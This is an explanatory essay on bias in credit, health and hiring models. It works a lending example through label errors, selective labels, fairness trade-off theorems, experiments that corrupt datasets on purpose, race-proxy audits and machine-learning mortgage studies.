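### When the recorded outcomes are wrong

Chen and colleagues left label errors out of their analysis. Suppose the lender's staff let late payers in group A catch up before recording anything, but record late payers in group B as defaulters even if they later pay in full. As a result, 20% of B's repaid loans are recorded as defaults. The lender knows everyone's area and savings, and has unlimited rows of data.

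Among high savers in B, 5% default. The staff wrongly record a fifth of the other 95% as defaulting, which adds 19 points and brings the recorded default rate to 24%. For low savers in B, the same error raises the rate from 20% to 36%. The records for A are correct. The lender doesn't know who belongs to which group, so its model learns the average recorded default rate for each combination of savings and area.

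| Savings | Area | Members of A | Members of B | True risk | Model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | North | 640 | 80 | 5% | 7.1% |
| High | South | 160 | 320 | 5% | 17.7% |
| Low | North | 160 | 120 | 20% | 26.9% |
| Low | South | 40 | 480 | 20% | 34.8% |

With a cutoff of 10%, the lender now accepts only high savers in the North. It refuses 92% of B and 36% of A, up from 60% and 20% when the labels were correct. The equal opportunity gap grows from 38 points to 57.

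Once the model had savings data, the postal area added nothing to its predictions, but the area is useful again because it predicts the recording error. Adding more rows only brings the scores closer to the wrong numbers in the table. Testing the model on borrowers it has not seen doesn't expose the problem, because their records contain the same error and the model accurately predicts what staff will write down.

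Adding more columns can make matters worse. If the lender added enough proxies, such as phone brand and former school, to reveal group membership exactly, it would score high savers in B at 24%, refuse every member of B, and go back to refusing only 20% of A. In *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) planted faults in real datasets and likewise found that label bias combined with proxies can do far more harm than underrepresentation.

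Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, proved that adding a column can make a model worse when the label is wrong, although analysts often assume that training will ignore a useless column. Analysts should leave a column out if, among people who are alike in the other columns, its correlations with the recorded outcome and the true outcome have opposite signs. The proof also covers a column that changes the score but has no correlation with the true outcome, as is the case for the postal area here. Dropping the postal area reduces the typical error in the lender's estimates of true risk from 10.2 points to 9.0.

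Dropping the area would improve the ranking, though the scores would still be wrong. High savers would all score 11.3%, so a lender that kept its 10% cutoff would refuse everyone. Suppose instead that the lender has money for 720 loans and gives them to the top-ranked applicants. With the area in the model, it lends to the high savers in the North, of whom 80 belong to B. Without the area, it has to choose at random among all high savers, and about 240 of the loans go to B. In both cases, 5% of borrowers default.

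Zanger-Tishler and colleagues developed the idea with an example from policing. If two people have the same number of past arrests, the one who lives where the police patrol heavily has probably committed fewer offences, because each offence there is more likely to lead to an arrest. A model trained on arrests correctly predicts that this person is more likely to be arrested again, but it would be wrong to read that prediction as a higher risk of offending. This reasoning depends on location having little effect on crime itself. When they combined 25,918 real felony arrest records with simulated offending, leaving out location helped under some assumptions about that effect and hurt under others. An analyst who has only the arrest records can't tell which assumption is right.

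Label errors unrelated to the inputs are much less harmful. If the lender's staff misrecorded 20% of everyone's repaid loans, high savers would score 24% and low savers 36% in both areas. The lender would have to raise its cutoff, but the model would still rank applicants correctly, and the area would still be no help in predicting repayment.

To correct biased labels, a lender needs better information about the rows it already has. For every 1,000 members of B, the records list 312 defaulters, 172 of whom actually repaid. Checking the payment histories of even 50 recorded defaulters would probably expose the problem. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues similarly suggest collecting the true outcome for a small sample when collecting it for everyone costs too much. This is harder in hiring, where an employer may have nothing like a payment history to check a supervisor's rating against.

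### Outcomes nobody sees

Even if the staff start recording payments correctly, the lender's past mistakes can persist. It now lends only to high savers in the North, so its new records, though accurate, include nobody from the South. Its 17.7% estimate for high savers in the South still depends on the old records, and another ten years of lending would add thousands of rows but no evidence about that group.

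Lenders tend to discover when they have underestimated a risk. If the lender had believed that low savers had a 5% risk of default, it would have lent to them and soon seen 20% of them default. Overestimates persist because of selective labels: the lender never sees whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

Lenders use *reject inference* methods to estimate how refused applicants would have repaid. A simple version gives each refused applicant the default rate of accepted applicants with the same recorded inputs, then retrains the model on all applicants. It assumes that applicants with the same recorded inputs were equally risky, whether the lender accepted or refused them.

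When loan officers use their own judgement, it is doubtful that rejected applicants would default at the same rate as accepted applicants with the same recorded data. Suppose 1,000 applicants have spent less than a year in their jobs. An officer accepts 100 of them because relatives have guaranteed their loans, which the database doesn't record, and 5% of these default. The 900 rejected applicants would have defaulted at a rate of 20%. Reject inference that assumes the same rate for both groups adds the 900 to the dataset without any new information about who repays, and gives all 1,000 a risk of 5%, when the true average is 18.5%.

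The assumption is safer if a fixed formula makes every decision from the recorded inputs. But then the lender either accepts or refuses everyone with the same inputs, so the method has no accepted applicants who match the refused ones and whose outcomes it can use. The lender has to extend the pattern it sees among safer applicants to riskier ones, without knowing whether it still holds.

Researchers can sometimes find evidence about refused applicants in other records. In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) used US credit reports to see how rejected mortgage applicants repaid other debts, such as car loans. Among people who got mortgages, default on other loans was highly correlated with default on the mortgage, which supports using other loans as a stand-in for the mortgage. But this approach can't help with a refused applicant who has no other loan.

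Blattner and Nelson also used the Community Reinvestment Act of 1977, which directs regulators to encourage banks to serve all parts of their local communities. Banks lend more just before regulators examine them under the Act, and the extra borrowers are people they would otherwise have narrowly refused. Their default rate indicates the risk near the cutoff and helps show how good the bank's screening is. If the rate is no higher than the average for the bank's borrowers, the screening barely predicts default. The method provides much less evidence about applicants far below the cutoff.

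When lenders refuse applicants with thin credit files, those files also stay thin for later lenders, which Blattner and Nelson call "credit score hysteresis". They trace the lower accuracy of credit scores for minority and low-income applicants mainly to the contents of credit files rather than to the scoring formula. The most direct remedy is for a lender to accept some applicants its model would refuse and see whether they repay, though this leads to some additional defaults.

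### Accurate records of the wrong outcome

Records can be complete and accurate and still measure the wrong thing. In the best-known example, American hospitals and insurers used a commercial algorithm to choose patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex illnesses. The algorithm didn't use race. It was trained to predict each patient's medical costs in the following year, which its maker treated as a measure of how much care the patient would need.

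Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, compared the algorithm's scores with the health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large academic hospital. The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups. But at the score that automatically qualified patients for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, because they received less care. Obermeyer and colleagues point to obstacles such as transport and childcare, and to distrust between patients and doctors. Because equally sick Black patients cost less, an accurate forecast of costs had to underestimate their needs.

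Obermeyer and colleagues isolated the effect of the label by training three new models in the same way on the same patients. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost, 21.0% when it was avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. All three models predicted all three outcomes reasonably well, so ordinary accuracy checks would have given little warning that the choice of label mattered so much.

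The algorithm's maker repeated the analysis on its own national dataset of 3.7 million patients, about 75 times as many as in the original study, and found the same problem. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues then worked with the company on a new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost. With the same patients and inputs, the excess fell 84%, to 7,758.

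The algorithm's inputs also included past costs. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues reanalysed the data that Obermeyer's team had released, which was synthetic to protect patients' privacy, and kept future cost as the label. A model with 128 inputs describing current health identified more of the patients who would be seriously ill the next year than one with 150 inputs, which also included past costs and demographics. The smaller model also selected more Black patients, whatever the size of the programme. The extra inputs had improved predictions of spending but worsened predictions of illness.

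Employers that train models on recruiters' past decisions have the same problem. It is smaller for lenders, because default is close to what they want to predict. But an organisation can use the remedy only if it has recorded a better measure of the outcome, or can start recording one. Obermeyer and colleagues had diagnoses and laboratory results, while many employers have little more than a hiring decision and a supervisor's rating.

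*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to tell whether a dataset needs more people from one group or a different label. The method, AEquity, trains a small network to compress and reconstruct each group's data, and uses the learning curve to estimate how many examples the network needs. If that number differs between groups with the same label, the label may mean something different for each group.

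Researchers tested the method on 1,024 patients from the health-cost data. Among patients labelled high-risk by total cost, the measure differed clearly between Black and white patients, but there was no significant difference when chronic conditions were the label. For chest X-rays, the method recommended collecting more data from particular groups, and doing so reduced differences in accuracy by 29% to 96.5%, depending on the diagnosis. The health-cost test is encouraging because it needed so few patients, but researchers already knew which label was better. The method can also choose only among recorded labels.

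### What perfect data leaves

Suppose the lender has corrected all these faults, so that it has the right label, accurate records, outcomes for everyone and as many rows as it wants. It refuses low savers. In both A and B, 20% of the people it refuses would have defaulted, a share known as the model's *precision*. Yet it also refuses 17% of the people in A who would have repaid, and 56% of those in B.

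Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why a model with equal precision in two groups generally can't have equal error rates as well. Let p be a group's default rate, let PPV be the precision, and let the miss rate be the share of defaulters whom the model fails to flag. The flagged defaulters then make up a share p × (1 − miss rate) of the whole group. For each flagged defaulter, the model also flags (1 − PPV) / PPV good borrowers. Multiplying the two gives the number of good borrowers wrongly flagged, as a share of the group. Good borrowers make up 1 − p of the group, so the share of them who are wrongly flagged is

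false-positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − miss rate)

If precision and the miss rate are the same in both groups but the default rate p differs, the false-positive rates must differ. In the savings example, 14% of B and 8% of A default. Suppose a better model has a precision of 0.5 and a miss rate of 0.4 in both groups. Among 1,000 members of B, it catches 84 of the 140 defaulters and wrongly flags 84 of the 860 good borrowers, a false-positive rate of 9.8%. Among 1,000 members of A, it catches 48 of the 80 defaulters and wrongly flags 48 of the 920 good borrowers, a rate of 5.2%.

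Chouldechova studied COMPAS, the reoffending score that ProPublica had criticised. In her data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. The score had about the same precision for both groups at the usual cutoffs, so its error rates had to differ between them.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a related theorem about scores rather than yes-or-no decisions in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). Unless the groups have equal default rates or the model predicts perfectly, scores that are calibrated in each group cannot also have the same average across groups for people with the same outcome. With correct labels, the lender's scores are calibrated, but good borrowers in B have an average risk score of 13.4%, compared with 7.6% in A.

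Better prediction makes the conflict less severe, though no lender can predict defaults perfectly, since a default may depend on an illness or a layoff that hasn't happened yet. In the table, the default rates stay at 14% and 8%, the miss rate stays at 0.4 in both groups, and only the precision varies.

| Precision | Good borrowers in B wrongly flagged | Good borrowers in A wrongly flagged | Gap |
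|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 39.1% | 20.9% | 18.2 points |
| 50% | 9.8% | 5.2% | 4.6 points |
| 80% | 2.4% | 1.3% | 1.1 points |

Both theorems, as usually stated, concern exact equality, and few organisations insist on that. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) allowed gaps of up to 5 points in precision, miss rates and false-positive rates. They found many combinations that met all three conditions, provided the groups' underlying rates differed by less than 20 points. In the table, a precision of 50% is enough to meet this standard. The tolerance may still be too generous for lending, because a gap of 4.6 points means a good borrower in B is almost twice as likely to be flagged as one in A.

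Bell and colleagues also searched five real datasets for selections of people that would satisfy all three conditions at a precision of 70%. Among 30,000 Taiwanese bank customers, where 24% of men and 21% of women defaulted, they found such selections at every size. Such selections were harder to find when the outcome was rare. For one outcome in a Ukrainian-language exam, which applied to 4% of female students and 11% of male students, no selection worked. This matters for lenders because most borrowers repay, so defaults are often rare.

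The search also used the true outcomes to decide whom to select, so it proves that a suitable selection exists, but a lender has to find one using only what it knows about applicants beforehand. Considering several characteristics at once makes this harder because fewer models are acceptable. Underlying rates differ at least as much between groups such as Black women and white men as between the broader groups, and usually more.

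*Embracing Contradiction* (2025) also considers the practical conflict smaller than the theorems suggest, and mentions the argument that these results often rest on hidden assumptions about how the data were produced. One such assumption is that the recorded rates are accurate. In the example with faulty labels, B's recorded default rate was 31.2%, but its true rate was 14%. A lender that trusted the records would overestimate both the risk of lending to B and how much its fairness measures had to conflict.

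## Experiments that plant known faults in datasets

A lender can't tell from its own records which labels are wrong, so it can't measure how much harm the wrong ones do. Researchers therefore take a dataset they treat as correct and damage part of it on purpose. Ceccon and colleagues did this with seven public datasets and found that label bias can do far more harm than underrepresentation.

### Seven datasets, damaged on purpose

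Five of the datasets are tables. In Adult, which comes from the 1994 US census, the model predicts who earned more than $50,000 a year. In Folktables, which comes from later census surveys, it predicts who has a job. In German it predicts which of a bank's loan applicants are good credit risks, in Compas which criminal defendants will not reoffend, and in Crime which communities have little violent crime. The other two datasets are medical images, NIH chest X-rays and Fitzpatrick17k skin photographs, from which the model predicts whether disease is present.

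The researchers damaged only the data they used to build the models. They tested every model on an untouched random sample of the original records and repeated each training run ten times. None of the models used the protected attribute as an input.

To simulate underrepresentation, the researchers deleted 20%, 80% or all of the disadvantaged group from the training data. To simulate label bias, they randomly changed some of the group's good outcomes to bad ones, so that a woman who earned $60,000 was recorded as a low earner. They measured proxy strength as the AUC of a second model that predicted group membership from the other inputs.

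The table shows the equal opportunity gap in percentage points. The model for the tabular datasets is a logistic regression. For the medical images, the "good" label is the presence of disease, because patients can get treatment if the model detects their disease.

| Dataset | Groups compared | Undamaged | Group removed | 20% of good labels flipped | All good labels flipped | Proxy strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
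| Adult | men, women | 8 | 21 | 21 | 55 | 0.93 |
| Adult | married, unmarried | 36 | 29 | 43 | 63 | 0.99 |
| Compas | white, Black | 17 | 16 | 21 | 15 | 0.69 |
| Crime | white, other | 33 | 28 | 39 | 67 | 0.98 |
| Folktables | white, other | 5 | 5 | 5 | 9 | 0.68 |
| German | over 25, 25 or under | 7 | 6 | 10 | 25 | 0.79 |
| NIH | men, women | 1 | 6 | 9 | 48 | above 0.99 |
| Fitzpatrick17k | lighter skin, darker skin | 9 | 11 | 16 | 28 | 0.89 |

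### Why missing people mattered so little

Removing the disadvantaged group widened the gap by a statistically significant amount only for women in Adult and in the X-rays. In Adult, almost all of the increase came from removing the last few women. Deleting 80% of the women widened the gap only from 8 points to 9, because the remaining fifth, roughly 2,000 people, was enough to fit a simple model.

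A model can also predict well for a group missing from its training data if the inputs relate to the outcome in the same way for that group. In the savings example, a lender with records only from group A would learn that 5% of high savers and 20% of low savers default. Those rates also hold for group B, so adding records from B would not improve the lender's predictions.

Women in Adult may have fared worse because of the dataset's column for family role, which has values such as "husband" and "wife". Married people are much more likely to be high earners, but a model trained only on men learns to raise the score of husbands and has no examples of wives. This explanation is a guess that the researchers did not test. The results also depended on the type of model. With a random forest, which combines many decision trees, removing women raised the gap from 10 points to 30.

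The gap for unmarried people shrank when the researchers removed them from the training data, but this is not evidence that missing data helps a group. In the Adult dataset, 45% of married people and 7% of unmarried people earned more than $50,000. A model trained only on married people therefore predicts high incomes more often. It correctly identifies more of the high earners among unmarried people (37% instead of 29%), but presumably also mistakes more low earners for high earners.

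Some of the datasets are too small to show much. German, the only one about loans, has 1,000 applicants, so a test sample of 100 contains about 11 young people who are good credit risks. Changing the decision for one of them moves the young group's rate by 9 points. The gap in the undamaged data had a standard deviation of 13 points across the ten runs, so a real effect of several points could easily go unnoticed.

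The tests also treat the original labels as true. The Compas dataset, for example, counts only reoffending that the authorities know about. If its records are already biased against one group, the test can't show whether more rows from that group would have helped or hurt.

### What wrong labels did

In the Adult dataset, flipping a fifth of women's high-income labels to low-income did as much harm as deleting all the women's records. The share of high-earning women the model identified fell from 53% to 40%. When the researchers flipped all of those labels, it fell to 5%, while the share for men barely changed from 61%.

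In Folktables, the same faults had little effect on the gap. Flipping 20% of the labels left it at 5 points, and flipping all of them raised it only to 9. Proxies are weak there, so the model can't easily separate the people with wrong labels from the rest, and part of the error falls on everyone. With all the labels flipped, the share of employed people it classified correctly fell from 79% to 66% in the disadvantaged group and from 83% to 75% among white people.

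The gap between groups can be a misleading measure of harm. In the Compas data, flipping every good label for Black defendants left the gap at 15 points, slightly smaller than before. But the model now recognised only 7% of the Black defendants who would not reoffend, down from 68%, and 22% of the white ones, down from 85%. A lender that tracked only the gap would see a similar change as an improvement, even though its model was rejecting most of the applicants who would repay.

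Adult and Crime have strong proxies, but their groups also differ widely in how often they have good outcomes, and either or both may make these datasets so sensitive to wrong labels. The X-rays help separate the two explanations, because men and women have almost the same disease rates (41% and 40%) but the images reveal sex nearly perfectly. Flipping all the X-ray labels raised the gap from 1 point to 48. When the researchers deleted the strongest proxies from Adult one at a time, the same label flips widened the gap less and less.

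Another experiment, in *Fair Bayesian Data Selection via Generalized Discrepancy Measures* (2025), planted label bias in a collection of face photographs. Doubling the bias from 0.2 to 0.4 more than tripled a measure of unequal treatment between groups, from 0.088 to 0.291, and cut accuracy from 85% to 77%.

### Leaving a group out on purpose

Ceccon and colleagues also combined the two faults and concluded that when a group's labels are slightly biased, it may be better to leave the group out of training altogether. The savings example shows how that could work. When staff recorded a fifth of B's repaid loans as defaults, the lender refused 92% of B. If it had trained on A alone, it would have refused 60% of B, the same as with correct labels.

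The evidence for this is weaker than the conclusion suggests. With 20% of the labels flipped, removing the group narrowed the gap in six of the eight comparisons, but in five of those the change was smaller than one standard deviation across runs. For young applicants in the German dataset, the change was 9 points with a standard deviation of 17. The exception was unmarried people in the Adult dataset, where the gap narrowed by 13 points with a standard deviation of 6, but removal had already narrowed that gap by 7 points with no labels flipped.

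An average over ten runs is more certain than any single run, so some of these improvements may be real. But a lender deploys one model, and on most of these datasets it could not count on an improvement. The lender would also have to know that B's labels were wrong, and if it knew that, it could start correcting them. Ceccon and colleagues warn against using their results as an excuse to neglect inclusion. They suggest that an organisation with only a few well-checked records from a disadvantaged group should save them for testing the model.

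### When a group's absence matters more

Deep learning models for images learn which features matter from the training data, so they may depend more on having every group represented in it. Removing women from the X-ray data lowered the share of disease the model detected in women from 44% to 39%. The change for darker skin in Fitzpatrick17k was not statistically significant.

In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) looked for a rule that predicts when a group's share of the training data matters. In their simplest test, a model classified red and green digits as odd or even. A model retrained without any red digits still classified them well, because colour has nothing to do with whether a digit is odd. A model retrained without any digits below 5 did much worse on those digits, because learning that 7 is odd doesn't help it classify 3.

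Researchers measured how far apart cases from two groups with the same label lie in a model's internal representation, the list of numbers it computes from each input before deciding. The farther apart the groups were, the more the model's accuracy on a group depended on that group's share of the training data. A skin-image model was almost 10% less accurate on pictures from one source if it had trained on none of them, while a chest X-ray model did equally well on older patients whether or not its training data included any. In two large radiology models, balancing the data by gender or race had little effect, but balancing it by type of scan or camera angle raised accuracy by 2 or 3 points.

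If lending models behave the same way, a shortage of self-employed applicants could matter more than a shortage of one racial group, because a self-employed person's income record looks quite different from an employee's. However, these experiments did not test this, and their groups were simple pairs in image and text data.

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), the best-known case against unbalanced data, tested three commercial programs that classify people as male or female from a photograph. The programs misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Two widely used test collections were 79.6% and 86.2% lighter-skinned, so a shortage of darker-skinned faces in the training data was a plausible cause of the gap.

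*Gender Shades* measured the errors but did not establish their cause, as *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (2018) pointed out. All three companies tested in *Gender Shades* released new versions within seven months, and their error rates for darker-skinned women fell by 18 to 30 percentage points. The companies attributed much of the improvement to better data, but outsiders could not check what else had changed, so they could not tell how much came from adding faces.

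In *How Does Gender Balance In Training Data Affect Face Recognition Accuracy?*, Albiero, Zhang and Bowyer (2020) controlled the training data for 42 models that decide whether two photographs show the same person. In one setting, a model trained on equal numbers of men and women recognised 81.7% of the women's matching pairs. This fell to 68.7% when women made up a quarter of the data, and to 55.2% when there were no women in it. The effect is much larger than most of those in the tabular data.

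The balanced model was still more accurate for men, recognising 86.6% of their pairs. Training only on women slightly lowered the women's figure, to 80.1%. *The Gender Gap in Face Recognition Accuracy Is a Hairy Problem* (2022) traced much of the remaining difference to the test photographs. The gap largely disappeared when researchers compared men and women whose pictures showed the same amount of face. Adding other people's records doesn't supply what is missing when hair covers part of a face, and the same is true of a thin credit file.

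### Merging records from a second source

An organisation that wants more records often has to get them from another organisation. Suppose the lender in the savings example buys records from a company that lent during a recession, when 17% of its high savers defaulted, compared with 5% of the lender's own. If the merged file has equal numbers of high savers from each lender, the model predicts an 11% default risk for all of them. With a cutoff of 10%, the lender now refuses everyone, although its own applicants are no riskier than before.

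Hospitals have the same problem when they pool patient records. Shen, Raji and Chen (2024), in *The Data Addition Dilemma*, trained models to predict deaths in 12 American intensive care units, then added records from other hospitals. To pick the most similar hospitals, they trained a classifier to tell two hospitals' records apart and chose the hospitals for which it did worst. At one hospital, adding records from the three most similar raised the AUC for all patients from 0.842 to 0.855, but accuracy for the worst-served group fell from 75% to 50%. At another, the same strategy raised the worst-served group's accuracy from 58% to 83%. Shen and colleagues attribute the decline to small samples, which is plausible with only 400 patients in each test set.

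Tan, Shen and Chen (2026) followed this up in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*. They trained a model on 1,000 patients from one hospital and added 1,000 from another. For Black patients, the best choice of second hospital raised accuracy by an average of 4.2 percentage points, the median choice raised it by 0.6, and the worst lowered it by 4.1. Choosing a hospital with a larger share of Black patients, or one whose patients resembled the target hospital's, did not reliably help. Even adding more records from the same hospital sometimes made the model less accurate for a group.

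Some of this is chance. At two of the hospitals, fewer than 2% of patients were Black, which is six or seven people in a test set of 400. In another dataset, adding emergency admissions to urgent ones lowered accuracy for Black patients by 4.2 points, but the urgent admissions included only 17 Black patients.

A more useful guide was mean discrepancy, Tan and colleagues' term for the difference between the share of a group that the model predicts will have an outcome and the share that actually has it. When a second source reduced this difference, accuracy tended to rise. That is partly arithmetic, because a model that predicts 6% too many deaths must be wrong about at least 6% of patients. An organisation can still check the discrepancy before it pays for data, though a lender could do so only for applicants it has accepted.

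Tan and colleagues recommend combining a well-chosen source with recalibration, which adjusts a finished model's scores to match observed outcomes. Their results support this for white patients, whose worst case improved from a loss of 3.4 points to a gain of 1.2 with recalibration. But a correction fitted to all patients together can be wrong for the smaller groups. The worst-case loss grew from 4.1 points to 5.9 for Black patients and from 3.4 to 13 for patients in the "other" category.

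### Looking for faults nobody planted

Ceccon and colleagues also tried to work backwards from a dataset to its faults. Their Data Bias Profile describes a dataset with three numbers. One is the difference between the groups' shares of the records, and another is the AUC for guessing group membership. The third, called separation difference, is meant to detect label bias:

separation difference = ½ × [(AUC of A over B − AUC of B over A) + (AUC within A − AUC within B)]

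Here "AUC of A over B" is the probability that the model ranks a random good case from A above a random bad case from B. Wrong labels in B mix up its good and bad cases, which should make them harder to separate.

With correct labels, the measure in the savings example is ½ × [(0.84 − 0.47) + (0.66 − 0.65)], or 0.19. After the staff misrecord a fifth of B's repaid loans, it rises, as it should, to ½ × [(0.87 − 0.32) + (0.66 − 0.57)], or 0.32. But it was already well above zero with correct labels, because more of A's good borrowers have high savings. If the lender had not recorded the postal area, the measure would have stayed at 0.19 even with the wrong labels.

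In the researchers' own tests, each number rose when they planted the matching fault, though on Compas the separation difference hardly moved. The profile also gave some indication of which remedy would work. Deleting the single strongest proxy greatly reduced unfairness towards unmarried people in Adult, where proxies are strong, but did almost nothing in Folktables. The researchers offer no threshold for too much bias and concede that it may be impossible to tell corrupted data from accurate data about groups that really differ. A lender would still have to inspect its records, but could use the profile to decide which to inspect first.

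### From planted faults to real lenders and employers

None of the seven datasets records a hiring decision, and the only one about loans is very small. The planted faults are also simpler than real ones. The researchers flipped labels at random within a group, whereas a supervisor might underrate mainly women who have taken parental leave. A gap in employment dates would then predict the error, and a model could learn that error even if it had no other way to identify women.

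Deleting people at random is equally artificial. Those who remain are still typical of their group, but the few people a bank has accepted may not be. The experiments leave out such selective labels, so their reassuring results about missing people apply to a bank that has few customers from group B by chance, but much less to one that has few because it refused them.

An organisation can still run the same experiment on its own records. Suppose a bank flips a fifth of the "repaid" labels for borrowers under 25, retrains its model and finds that the new model would accept half as many of them. The bank then knows that such errors would do serious harm, and that checking young borrowers' payment histories deserves priority over buying more rows. It can't learn from this experiment how many of those labels are already wrong.

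## What loan records show about proxies and thin credit files

Experiments with planted faults show how much harm a fault could do. Researchers need real loan records to measure the actual harm in American lending, but most of those records omit the borrower's race.

### Guessing race from a surname and an address

Federal rules generally forbid lenders from asking applicants for car loans, credit cards and other non-mortgage credit about their race or ethnicity. An auditor who wants to know whether a car lender charges Black customers more therefore has to estimate which customers are Black. Mortgages are an exception because the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act requires lenders to record and report applicants' race and ethnicity, which helps explain why so much of the research is about home loans.

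The usual method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It takes the racial mix of people with a given surname from census tables and adjusts it for where the person lives:

P(race | surname, area) = P(race | surname) × P(area | race) / (sum of the same product over all races)

Here P(area | race) is the share of all people of that race who live in the area. Suppose 40% of people who share a woman's surname are Black and 60% are white. Her area is home to 3 in every 100,000 Black Americans and 1 in every 100,000 white Americans. The products are in the ratio 0.4 × 3 to 0.6 × 1, or 1.2 to 0.6, so the probability that she is Black is 67%. A later version of the method adds first names. If hers is twice as common among Black people as among white people, the ratio becomes 2.4 to 0.6 and the probability rises to 80%. An auditor may then record her as Black, the most likely group.

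The multiplication is valid only if surnames are unrelated to addresses among people of the same race. That condition fails when relatives who share a surname live near each other.

Federal regulators relied on such estimates in a series of car-loan cases that began in 2013 with an $80 million order against Ally Bank. Republican congressional staff called the method "junk science". Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, tested the version that uses first names on 1.85 million voters in North Carolina, where people state their race when they register. Of the voters it labelled Black, 74% were Black and 22% were white. It labelled 32% of the Black voters in the sample as white.

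Xin and colleagues tested how such errors affect an audit by giving each voter the average car insurance premium for a standard driver of the same age and sex in the same postal area. The table shows how many more dollars per month each group paid than white voters. For the middle column, they replaced each voter's premium with the average for that voter's true race and then compared the guessed groups, which isolates the effect of putting people in the wrong group.

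| Group | True race | Effect of mislabelling alone | Guessed race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 2.04 | 1.68 | 1.77 |
| Black | 2.66 | 1.71 | 3.42 |
| Hispanic | 3.55 | 2.52 | 3.32 |

Mislabelling alone shrinks every gap. The voters labelled Black include many white voters, so their average excess is $2.08 instead of $2.66. The voters labelled white include Black and other minority voters, who raise that group's average by $0.37, leaving a gap of $1.71 between the two labelled groups.

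Yet the audit with guessed race overstates the gap for Black voters. The method relies partly on addresses, so it tends to identify Black voters in mostly Black areas and miss those in mostly white ones. If insurance costs more in mostly Black areas, the people it labels Black pay more than Black voters as a whole. After adjusting for age, sex and the area's income, poverty and unemployment, the gap was still larger by guessed race ($2.27) than by true race ($1.74).

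Guessing race from addresses exaggerates the disparity when the lender's decision depends on the address, and understates it when the decision depends on something else. In the savings example, suppose an auditor guesses that everyone in the South belongs to group B and everyone in the North to group A. If the lender decides by area alone, it refuses everyone in the South and no one in the North, so the auditor finds a gap of 100 points when the true gap is 60. If the lender decides by savings, it refuses 52% of people in the South and 28% in the North, so the auditor finds a gap of 24 points when the true gap is 40.

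The insurance premiums varied only by postal area, age and sex, so location played an unusually large role in this test. A loan's price also depends on the borrower's own record. Evidence from lending is mixed. Two mortgage studies that Xin and colleagues cite found that using guessed race exaggerated disparities, while a study of loan approvals found that it understated them. Xin and colleagues recommend using such audits to decide what to investigate, and suggest that a trusted third party could hold data on people's true race and run the comparison without showing the data to the company.

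### Better algorithms on the same mortgage records

A lender can replace logistic regression with a machine-learning model without collecting more data about applicants. In *Predictably Unequal?*, Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022) studied who would benefit from this change, using about 10 million US mortgages made between 2009 and 2013. They compared the default risks predicted by a logistic regression with those predicted by random forest and XGBoost, two methods that combine many decision trees.

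The random forest estimated a lower risk than the logistic regression for about 65% of white and Asian borrowers, compared with about 50% of Black and Hispanic borrowers, according to a plain-language summary of *Predictably unequal?*. These shares don't show how much each borrower gained.

The new model could produce this pattern in two ways. It might infer borrowers' race from combinations of inputs, which Fuster and colleagues call triangulation. Or it might simply be more flexible, and so capture more accurately how the permitted inputs relate to default.

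Suppose low savings raise risk only for people who have just started a job, and each row below describes a quarter of the applicants. A model that adds one amount for low savings and another for a new job can't represent this, so its scores are wrong in every row.

| Savings | Job | True risk | Additive model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Long-held | 5% | 1.25% |
| High | New | 5% | 8.75% |
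| Low | Long-held | 5% | 8.75% |
| Low | New | 20% | 16.25% |

A flexible model learns the true risks, so applicants in the two middle rows now look safer and everyone else looks riskier. If 55% of group A and 45% of group B are in the middle rows, a larger share of group A benefits, even though the model has inferred nothing about group membership.

Giving the simple model each borrower's race is one way to separate the two explanations. The simple model should then match the flexible one if the flexible model's advantage came from inferring race, but improve little if the advantage came from patterns like the one in the table. Fuster and colleagues concluded that flexibility accounted for most of the unequal effects in the mortgage data.

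They then put the predictions into a model of competing lenders. Machine learning lowered interest rates for the groups that already paid less, which widened the difference in rates. But it also let some people in disadvantaged groups get a mortgage they otherwise couldn't. Blattner and Nelson cite a 2020 draft of the same study as a warning that machine learning can reduce approvals for disadvantaged groups, so the result for approvals may depend on the details of the simulation. The predictions are also based on loans that lenders had granted, so they are less informative about the people most likely to gain or lose access.

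If triangulation was a minor factor, lenders can't expect to prevent most of this effect by looking for proxies for race. The model has found a real pattern in risk that applies to some groups more often than others.

### How much a credit file reveals about sex

Other credit records also contain information about protected groups, though not always much. In *Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring*, Navya, Sreekanth and Uma Sankari (2026) trained models to predict the sex of 30,000 Taiwanese credit card customers from the rest of their records. The best model reached an AUC of 0.65, where 0.5 is chance. Models given age and marital status did better than those given only financial data. Among the financial inputs, the credit limit and the most recent bill were especially informative.

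The models that predicted default looked fair by the usual measures. Adverse impact ratios were close to 1, reaching 0.99 in one version, and differences in error rates were small. Navya and colleagues conclude that standard audits miss a hidden structural bias, but their evidence supports the narrower conclusion that the inputs contain some information about sex and that these models hardly treated men and women differently because of it. The same inputs could do more harm in another model, especially one trained on biased labels.

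The models were also right only 76% to 78% of the time. About three quarters of the customers did not default, so predicting that everyone would pay would be about as accurate. Lenders have reason to be cautious about drawing either reassurance or alarm from these models.

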